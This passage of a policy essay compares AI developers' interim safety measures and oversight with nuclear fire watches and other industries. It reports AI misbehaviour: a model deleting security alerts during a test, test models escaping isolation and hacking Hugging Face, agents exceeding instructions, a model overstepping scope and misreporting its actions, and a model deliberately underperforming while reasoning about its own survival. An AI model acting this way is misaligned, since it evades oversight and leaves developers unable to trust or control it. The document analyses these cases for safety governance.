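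But even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it had no definitive test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, while it worked on something better. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently.

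The gap was foreseeable. OpenAI had made an important safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which it did not yet know how to measure. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", areas where severe harm is possible but the company is still working out the threat and how to draw out the ability.

OpenAI thus used two different burdens of proof in the same release. It treated the model as dangerous for hacking despite having no definitive evidence that it was. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where it treated the model as safe without definitive evidence of safety. Had it applied the hacking standard to both, it would have added the misalignment safeguards, leaving little to dispute.

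Some evidence supports OpenAI. Irregular found that the model often gave up or asked for hints despite its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. A very autonomous model would not behave this way. But OpenAI's system card says that the cyber results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulated attack, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. It had found a flaw in the test that nobody had planned. This doesn't prove that the model was autonomous enough to trigger the safeguards, but it makes it hard to say that OpenAI had ruled that out.

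A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The question arose again in July 2026, after two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) referred back to the February dispute because the safeguards at issue then are meant for models that work against their developers' intentions. The incident shows that OpenAI had at least some models that could do a lot of damage with nobody directing them, though we can infer little from it about GPT-5.3-Codex in particular.

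OpenAI has since added more of these protections. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company now monitors all internal use of its models with access to tools, and trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, to check that the barriers hold. These measures address the gap much better than account bans do, but OpenAI introduced most of them after the break-in.

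### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safeguard levels

Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that reached a threshold needed a specified level of safeguards, and Anthropic could move a model up a level early as a precaution. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced these fixed levels with the looser approach of version 3 and gave three reasons for the change.

The first problem was that the tests were ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal it could show to governments and other companies. Instead, it kept adding safeguards because it was unsure whether a model had crossed one, and that uncertainty was a poor argument for anyone else to act.

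Anthropic's second reason was that the US government had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that one company might be unable to implement the higher-level safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights. The report found that its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

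Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. That is to its credit, because a company that quietly weakened the requirement could have kept claiming full compliance.

Still, the first reason is awkward, because a rule to apply safeguards unless the danger can be ruled out is meant for ambiguous cases, and in biology it worked as intended. As Anthropic says, ambiguity weakens the case for persuading other companies, but it is no less reason to protect its own models. The third reason matters more. By this argument, a developer that can neither rule out the danger nor build the required safeguard can only hold the model back, and Anthropic changed the policy before it reached that point.

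Critics object to this loss of an automatic consequence. Calvin complains about the lost commitment to stop. The Midas Project complains more broadly that when safety commitments conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way", and that the companies write the standards by which others judge them. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes and thinks they often reveal alarming or embarrassing things. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company could not game. He notes that Anthropic has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one.

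The later revisions are smaller. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the AI research threshold and stated more plainly that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Version 3.2 gave the company's trust more say over outside review. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat Anthropic had in mind.

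Under version 3, then, Anthropic can still take precautions as strong as before, or stronger. It has more freedom to decide when.

### The models held back in autumn 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic used that sort of freedom in the autumn. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

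On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. Jain described this as a trade-off, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) says in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

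In its November post, OpenAI gives Astra as an example of holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". It now also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases.

Anthropic made its announcement on 30 November in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay described several delays, which some of the coverage conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage about releases. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited the use of one frontier model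 inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it wants to meet before this training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

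| Decision | Reason given | Gap it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses training | Agents had exceeded their instructions | Weak safeguards against misaligned models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authority and reported its work badly | None in the tests, which found the problem |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | Its misuse classifiers were below standard | Weak safeguards against misuse |
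| Anthropic limits internal use of a model | It needed more testing and better monitoring | Partly an evaluation gap, partly weak safeguards |
| Anthropic delays the next training run | It had raised its standards | Security and alignment work still to do |

Only one of these decisions was clearly a response to an evaluation gap. Astra's case was almost the opposite of Opus 4's, because OpenAI had a test that still worked and Astra did badly on it. Holding Astra back was an ordinary decision not to release a product that had failed. The slower release in August, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, is a better example of precaution.

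The autumn decisions still show that both companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety, which was reasonable to doubt. But they are weak evidence of what either company would do if its tests were inconclusive and its safeguards looked adequate, a more common and more tempting situation.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it.

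### Safeguards against the wrong danger

A stronger safeguard, like a fire watch, has to replace the protection lost because of the gap. Most precautionary safeguards protect against misuse by customers. If a developer cannot tell whether its model would help a terrorist, a classifier that blocks dangerous biology content is a good substitute for knowing. But the classifier does very little if the developer cannot tell whether the model would sabotage the developer itself, because the model needs no customer account and may do its damage inside the company before any release.

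Some safeguards against misuse by people can also help against a model that acts harmfully on its own. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's tool calls and outputs as well as users' requests, so it might detect an attack that the model starts itself. Strong security around the weights would make it harder for a thief to steal the model and for the model to copy itself out. But a monitor that checks for known hacking techniques could easily miss a small flaw that a model hides in ordinary code.

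GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 when the outside group Apollo Research told it to sabotage the training of another model. That was up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex and better than human experts. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of sabotage. The tests measured what the model could do when instructed, in short tasks and without realistic monitoring, so the score does not mean that it would sabotage training unprompted.

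Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Precaution has an advantage over better testing here because OpenAI applies its biology safeguards whatever the score, so a model cannot avoid them by underperforming. The advantage disappears where the developer still relies on low scores. OpenAI used two tests to rule out High ability in AI self-improvement for the same model, and deliberate underperformance on those tests could have made that conclusion wrong.

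Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, like the one for Opus 4.6, are a precaution aimed at the right danger, a model with goals of its own, and they describe how the company has reduced the risks. But a report is only an argument about safeguards. It reduces the risk if the company adds protection wherever the argument turns out to be weak. Limiting a model's internal use until the monitoring improves, as Anthropic did in the autumn, is a more direct response.

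### When every model gets the same rating

A precautionary rating also becomes less informative the more often a developer uses it. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance its model has a dangerous ability. Every model with the ability passes the test, and so do 30% of the models without it. If the model passes, the probability rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%, so a pass is a real warning.

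A few years later, models have generally become better at the test, and 90% of the harmless ones pass. A pass now raises the probability from 10% to only 11%. The developer still cannot rule out the danger, so it applies the same safeguards and publishes the same rating, even though the result provides almost no information.

Readers of a system card can't see this change. "We cannot rule it out" could mean that the developer thinks the danger is fairly likely, or that the developer no longer learns anything from the test. OpenAI's repeated High rating in biology is consistent with either. The same ambiguity caused difficulty for Anthropic, as a developer, when it tried to use its precautions as evidence for stronger laws.

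The safeguards may still be worth having, since 11% is well above the 2.5% break-even point for the filters in the earlier example. But at the next threshold, a developer that has spent a year applying the same safeguards to every model may have no way to test whether they are still enough. Publishing a rough probability with each rating would help, even a range as wide as 5% to 30%. Developers should also keep paying for slow tests such as laboratory trials, because even a late result about an old model can show whether the precaution was necessary.

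### Whether rivals follow

If one company filters dangerous requests and a rival offers an equally capable model without filters, an attacker can use the rival's model. The first company then bears the expense of filtering while preventing much less harm than it hoped. Its filters would still stop people who do not bother to switch, but probably not the most determined attackers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that rivals often follow when one company adopts a responsible practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and some companies have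 since added classifiers for biological weapons.

Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi goes further, arguing that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that those practices are still "woefully inadequate". The two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI had its own incidents to respond to, and it paused training and shelved Astra two months before Anthropic announced its pause, so neither company was obviously following the other.

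How much a company loses by going first is also uncertain. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors expected the delay to ruin the company.

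The objection about rivals is also weaker for misalignment than for misuse. If Anthropic restricts a model that might sabotage its systems, those systems are safer whatever OpenAI does. A developer that is unsure whether it can trust its own model therefore has a selfish reason to be careful.

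## Ending interim measures: deadlines, outside review and enforcement

A temporary measure that works takes away some of the pressure to repair the fault behind it. Once a fire watch is in place and nothing burns, the repair can easily wait for next year's budget. But the added risk keeps growing, even if the measure itself gets no worse:

added risk = added risk per year × years in place

Suppose a plant has replaced a broken fire barrier with a patrol, and this adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a fire that disables both shutdown systems. The added risk is about 1 in 87,000 over six weeks, about 1 in 6,700 over 18 months, and 1 in 2,000 over five years. A regulator could reasonably accept the patrol for six weeks and refuse it for five years.

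### The move to NFPA 805

The NRC's 1980 fire rules are very specific. For example, if both of the systems that can shut a reactor down run through the same area, the plant has to put a fire barrier between them or keep them at least 20 feet apart, with detectors, automatic sprinklers and nothing flammable in between. Many plants could not do this in their existing buildings. By 2001 the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

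In June 2004 the NRC gave plants the alternative of adopting NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Under it, a plant models how fires would start and spread, works out which ones would threaten a safe shutdown, and concentrates its money on those.

The new option created an awkward incentive. A plant that studied its fire risks thoroughly would probably discover that it was breaking some of the old rules, and the NRC could then penalise it. A plant that did not look would have nothing to report. So the NRC issued an interim enforcement policy with the new rule, in which it promised not to penalise such violations during the move if the plant met four conditions:

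- The plant found the violation through its work on the new standard, or would probably have found it that way.
- It put compensatory measures in place within a reasonable time, and would correct the violation by the end of the move.
- Its routine checks were unlikely to have found the violation earlier.
- The violation was not deliberate.

At first this protection lasted two years from the date a plant declared its intention to move. The NRC raised it to three years in 2006, and later extended it again so that other plants could learn from two pilot plants. The second extension was sensible, since nobody had done such an analysis for a whole reactor, but it also meant that fire watches across the country could continue for as long as the pilots took. In 2008 the NRC expected to evaluate the pilots by March 2009, but it did not approve them until 2010.

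By October 2012, 57 of the country's 104 reactors had stayed with the old rules and the other 47 were switching, according to GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012). All the plants GAO contacted that had stayed with the old rules gave the cost of switching as a reason. In April 2020, nearly 16 years after the new rule, NRC's *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* (2020) still referred to plants in transition.

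The NRC eventually set firm deadlines. When it approves a plant's new fire programme, it writes dates for the remaining work into the plant's licence conditions, and it considers enforcement if the plant misses one. But those dates apply only from the approval, and some plants had already relied on fire watches for years by then.

### What the auditors found

GAO visited 10 of the 65 nuclear sites for its 2008 audit, when 46 reactors planned to adopt the fire protection standard NFPA 805. At one reactor, staff had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals around openings in walls and floors. The NRC had told plants in its guidance to repair fire protection as quickly as possible, but did not say how long they could rely on a substitute.

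The NRC also had no central register of long-running compensatory measures, so it could not easily tell how common they were. GAO recommended that the NRC create one and address the safety concerns about extended use. The NRC called the report accurate and complete but did not comment on the recommendations.

Four years later, GAO found that the NRC had not implemented the recommendation about extended use. The NRC had developed ways to measure how quickly its staff resolved the underlying problems. It had also published an online list of the exemptions it had approved, but the list did not include fire watches. It now defined a compensatory measure as "extended" once it had been in place for more than 18 months, which is less than a third as long as the five-year fire watch.

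A definition like this is useful for counting, but a plant that passes 18 months does not have to change anything. In the defence department's cybersecurity scheme, by contrast, a contractor that has not closed its gaps within 180 days loses its conditional status.

The safety record partly supports the NRC. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and the NRC rated them all as having limited safety significance. No fire since Browns Ferry has threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. But this was only about ten fires a year across more than 100 reactors, and a missing seal matters only if a fire starts in the room next to it. A plant could use a bad substitute for decades without finding out. GAO's ten sites were not a representative sample, so the five-year case shows that a fire watch could last that long but not how often one did.

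### The petition for a time limit

In May 2017, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, petitioned the NRC for a binding rule on compensatory measures for fire protection. The rule would have set which measures a plant may use, under which conditions, and for what maximum time. The NRC refused in April 2020.

The petitioners argued that plants did not have to follow the existing advice because it was only guidance. They cited Waterford, which had redefined its continuous fire watch, and said the NRC had taken no enforcement action there. The NRC agreed that guidance is not enforceable. But each plant's licence requires it to carry out its approved fire protection programme, which lists the measures. A plant that fails to post a required fire watch is therefore violating its licence.

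That answer means the NRC can make a plant start a fire watch and keep it going, but it does not help much when the plant's operator is happy to keep the watch going forever.

The petitioners also said that neither inspectors nor plant staff could tell from the guidance when a measure had been in place too long. The NRC replied that it expects plants to make repairs as promptly as their safety significance requires, and that its inspectors at each site check the plant's repair records every day. It said most of the long-running measures were either at plants moving to NFPA 805, which had deadlines in their licences, or for certain known problems on which the NRC had suspended enforcement until a date that had since passed. It acknowledged that some measures had been in place for a long time but said this "does not introduce a safety concern", because the plants' other layers of protection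 still worked.

The last reply is the weakest, because by its reasoning a plant could leave any single layer broken indefinitely. The NRC had also seen at Palisades that a patrol does little when the fault is in a different layer.

The reply about deadlines is much better, but it helps the petitioners. Where the NRC had set a date, it could say when the interim measures would end and what would happen if they did not end on time. For the measures outside those two groups, the NRC gave no figure, which GAO's proposed register would have provided.

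The third complaint was that the public had no say in the guidance. The NRC noted that it had published its main fire protection guide for comment in 2009, held a public meeting and answered 97 comments. But it had not asked for comments on its 2005 notice about how a plant may choose a compensatory measure other than the listed one, because it considered that notice merely informational.

A reasonable argument against a single maximum, which the NRC did not really make, is that some repairs take much longer than others. A plant can clear a blocked sprinkler head in an afternoon, while rerouting the cables of a shutdown system may have to wait for the reactor's next refuelling. A limit long enough for the cables would be far too long for the sprinkler. The obvious alternative is to set a separate date for each repair with the regulator's agreement, as the NRC was already doing for the plants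 that moved to NFPA 805.

### Old encryption in card payments

The payment-card industry set a single deadline for everyone and had to move it once. In October 2014, researchers published an attack on SSL, an old method of encrypting internet traffic. In April 2015, the council that runs the industry's security standard stopped accepting SSL and the earliest versions of its successor, TLS, as strong encryption. Companies could no longer build them into new systems and had until 30 June 2016 to remove them from old ones.

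In the meantime, each company that still used the old methods needed a written plan recording where it used them and for what data, how it was reducing the risk, how it would watch for new attacks, how it would keep the old methods out of new systems, and when it would stop using them.

In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline by two years, to 30 June 2018. The switch was technically simple, but merchants, banks and payment processors had run into more business problems than the council expected. Companies that handle payments for others still had to offer a secure connection by June 2016, so that merchants who were ready could switch. Payment terminals in shops could keep using the old methods after 2018 if someone had verified that the known attacks did not work on those terminals.

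The process took a little over three years, compared with more than 15 for NFPA 805. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most companies only had to change software, not modify a nuclear plant. But compliance was also easier to check in the card industry, because an outside scanning company can connect to a merchant's server and see within seconds whether it still accepts SSL. Before the deadline, a merchant could answer a failed scan with its migration plan. Afterwards, it had to show that its system was not vulnerable.

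### Waking watches in British flats

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. Owners of other tall buildings discovered that their buildings had flammable cladding too. Residents of tall buildings normally stay in their flats if there is a fire elsewhere in the building, but with dangerous cladding everyone may have to get out quickly. Many buildings had no shared alarm, so the owners hired people to patrol day and night and wake the residents if there was a fire. Fire chiefs' guidance described these patrols, known as a waking watch, as temporary.

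The median cost of the patrols in England was about £11,400 a month for each building, or £137 for each home, according to government figures from October 2020. That is roughly £137,000 a year for a building, and the patrols do not make the cladding any less flammable. In December 2020 the government announced a £30 million fund to replace patrols with alarms. It opened another round of funding in 2023, six years after the fire, because some buildings still had patrols.

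The patrols continued despite their expense because the residents, who often paid for them through their service charges and had good reason to want the cladding replaced, had no power to order the work. Meanwhile, owners, developers and the government argued about who should pay for it. An alarm is cheaper than a patrol and probably more reliable, but it is still an interim measure, and these advantages make it easier to live with for another few years.

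Something similar could happen with AI. If a developer releases a model with a weak substitute for a safety test, the public carries much of the extra risk but cannot order the developer to build a better test.

### End dates at AI developers

AI developers rarely give an interim measure an end date. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it gave no end date but said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that OpenAI itself judges. It also gave no date for replacing the substitute tests it used to judge GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy. Anthropic's six-week training delay has an end date, but the date sets only when training will start, not how good the security has to be by then.

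Anthropic had an explicit rule for one kind of interim period, when staff use a new model internally before its alignment audit is complete. The audit checks whether the model behaves as intended, but the head of the company's scaling policy "can (and usually will)" allow internal use before it is finished. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company then had to finish the audit "within a reasonable period of time", which is so vague that it would be hard to tell whether an audit was late.

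Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best source of actual dates. It is a public list of non-binding safety goals that the company introduced in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" on its own staff, since many of the goals need several departments to cooperate. The company keeps an archive of old goals and a dated log of changes, so outsiders can check its progress.

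| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as done on 2 April |
| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
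| Prototype for tracing outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Done |
| Check training data and audit alignment | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks as well as the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a fairly good record for eight months. Anthropic postponed one deadline by four and a half months. It announced the delay ten days before the original date, explaining that it wanted the same people to work on broader security improvements first. When it declared the project finished, it acknowledged that it had mostly built prototypes and had not focused on matching physical security.

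The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The alignment goal is a more doubtful case. Anthropic had kept its public description of how Claude should behave up to date and had run its alignment assessments. But it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with that description, because its other reviews were already catching everything the check found. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date and said it wanted more time to think about which alignment goals are most effective.

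Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible. Anthropic tried this one before dropping it, and later repeated it once on a sample with the same result. But the company has promised to try not to weaken goals "because we simply can't execute", and only Anthropic can say whether that happened here. The roadmap now has no dated alignment goal, apart from a general promise to publish updates to Claude's constitution, the public description of its intended behaviour, within 90 days of using a model trained on them.

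Neither the roadmap nor its archive includes a goal to replace the tests of automated research that stopped working with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was in practice an interim measure. The company has set dates for its data centres, policy papers and attack investigations, but not for a better test. It may not know how to build one, but it could still set a date for trying, as it did for the jailbreak system. In February it described that system as a research problem in which it had only moderate confidence.

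Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January. By 1 January it wants to investigate, with little or no human help, some cyberattacks on its products, and to keep complete central records of its critical AI development work. It aims to make a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The only definite consequence of missing any of these goals is an entry in the log.

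### What outside reviewers cover

An outsider who checks a developer's work could make up for some of this. Anthropic has used METR for several such reviews in 2026, but each covered a limited part of the company's argument. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. In May, METR published its review of the automated research section of the February Risk Report. In both cases, it wrote a second version of its review to cover changes Anthropic was making to the report, so a reviewer can at least update a review while the developer rewrites the argument.

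The review of the same section in the August report took longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 12 weeks after the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside review should bring this sort of disagreement to light. An NRC inspector's objection can end with a plant shutting down, but METR can do little more than publish its view and argue with Anthropic. By November Anthropic had also moved on to newer models, so the finding came too late to affect decisions about the old ones.

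On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR reported that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that it had been unable to show this evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

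Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His point is fair, but also convenient for a company with competitors. Nuclear plants and banks keep secrets from the public too, but their regulators can see the secret material and order them to act on it.

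### What embedded assessors may publish

Since the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone further and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The terms differ a lot, and the evaluators had to bargain for them. Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Yet people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened.

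Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the result a week later. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

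OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the terms for its four assessors, who started in November. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
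| SecureBio, for Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and possible delays |
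| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Of these, Transluce's work comes closest to checking for evaluation gaps, because it examines the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will look at how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. But the pilot lasts only six weeks. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would also look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

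Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. The rule about what employees tell Apollo is stricter. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off since September, for example, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but not that it was the monitor.

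Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

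thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and thought it had picked good evaluators. He also wrote that the access falls well short of the "employee-level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. His more serious complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

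Interim measures most need somebody to come back on the agreed date and check whether the developer has fixed the problem. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant permanently, partly for this reason. An assessor with a six-week or four-month contract may well have left by then, and the developer decides whether to invite it back. METR's wider role at Anthropic is better suited to these checks because it covers the company's practices. The auditors due under the White House accord could also do them, but a company that ignored the auditors would face no penalty.

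### What an authority can enforce

California's SB 53, the law behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, makes the promises in a developer's safety framework legally binding. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer keeps them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The developer writes the framework, though, and can change it. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to replace a failed test by the end of June. If it does nothing, the attorney general could presumably sue in July. But the developer could drop the promise in May and explain why. If it had only promised a new test "within a reasonable period", the attorney general would have very little to sue over. And a missed date on Anthropic's roadmap would probably not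 count as a violation, because the company has a separate framework for complying with this law.

California used much older laws when it did sue a leading developer over safety. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the legal claims are public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

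*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 for each violation, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counts very many violations. The other requests matter more. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). A court order could require specific safeguards by set dates. But the state sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a judgment may be years away.

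The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can act even if a developer has not broken a promise.

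The Act does not set a maximum duration for an interim measure either, but Article 93 provides a way to get one. Before ordering a provider to act, the Commission may discuss the problem with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The NRC did something quite similar with NFPA 805, when plants proposed their own repairs and the deadlines became part of their licences.

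A developer that cannot tell whether its model would sabotage its code could, for instance, offer to have two engineers approve every change starting now, and to have a working test within a year. The Commission should then ask what happens if nobody has managed to build the test by then, which is quite possible. It would be unreasonable to fine a company for failing to solve an open research problem. But the developer could agree in advance that the model will lose its access to the code on that date unless the Commission accepts a new argument for continuing. The developer would then have to justify the extension, whereas a plant with an unlimited fire watch only has to keep paying for the patrol.

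## Re-checking earlier findings against newer guidance

If a developer builds the test it was missing, or NIST finishes its guidance on uplift, the developer will already have released several models based on older tests. Someone then has to judge whether those release decisions are still justified.

An authority can let old approvals stand (known as grandfathering), re-check an approval only after a specific trigger, such as an accident or a failed test, or re-check every approval against the new standard. Grandfathering takes little work and gives companies certainty, but it leaves the public exposed to any risks the old standard missed. A full re-check finds the most errors, but it requires a lot of work on approvals that turn out to be fine. Re-checking only after a trigger takes less work than a full re-check, but it depends on somebody noticing the trigger.

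### The NRC's backfit test

Many American reactors are older than the rules that now apply to new ones. When the NRC wants to impose a new requirement on a plant it has already approved, it calls this a backfit, and it has limited its own power to do so. Under the backfit rule it adopted in 1988, the agency has to show by analysis that:

1. the change would bring a substantial increase in the overall protection of public health and safety, or of the country's security
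2. this extra protection justifies the direct and indirect costs to the plant.

Here the regulator bears the burden of proof, the opposite of the rule that a developer must apply safeguards unless it can rule out a danger.

Suppose a new rule would cost a plant $4 million and cut the chance of a severe accident from 3 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. The accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, a unit that multiplies the number of people by the dose each receives. If the plant has 20 years left, the change avoids, on average:

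(2 / 100,000) × 20 × 2,000,000 = 800 person-rem

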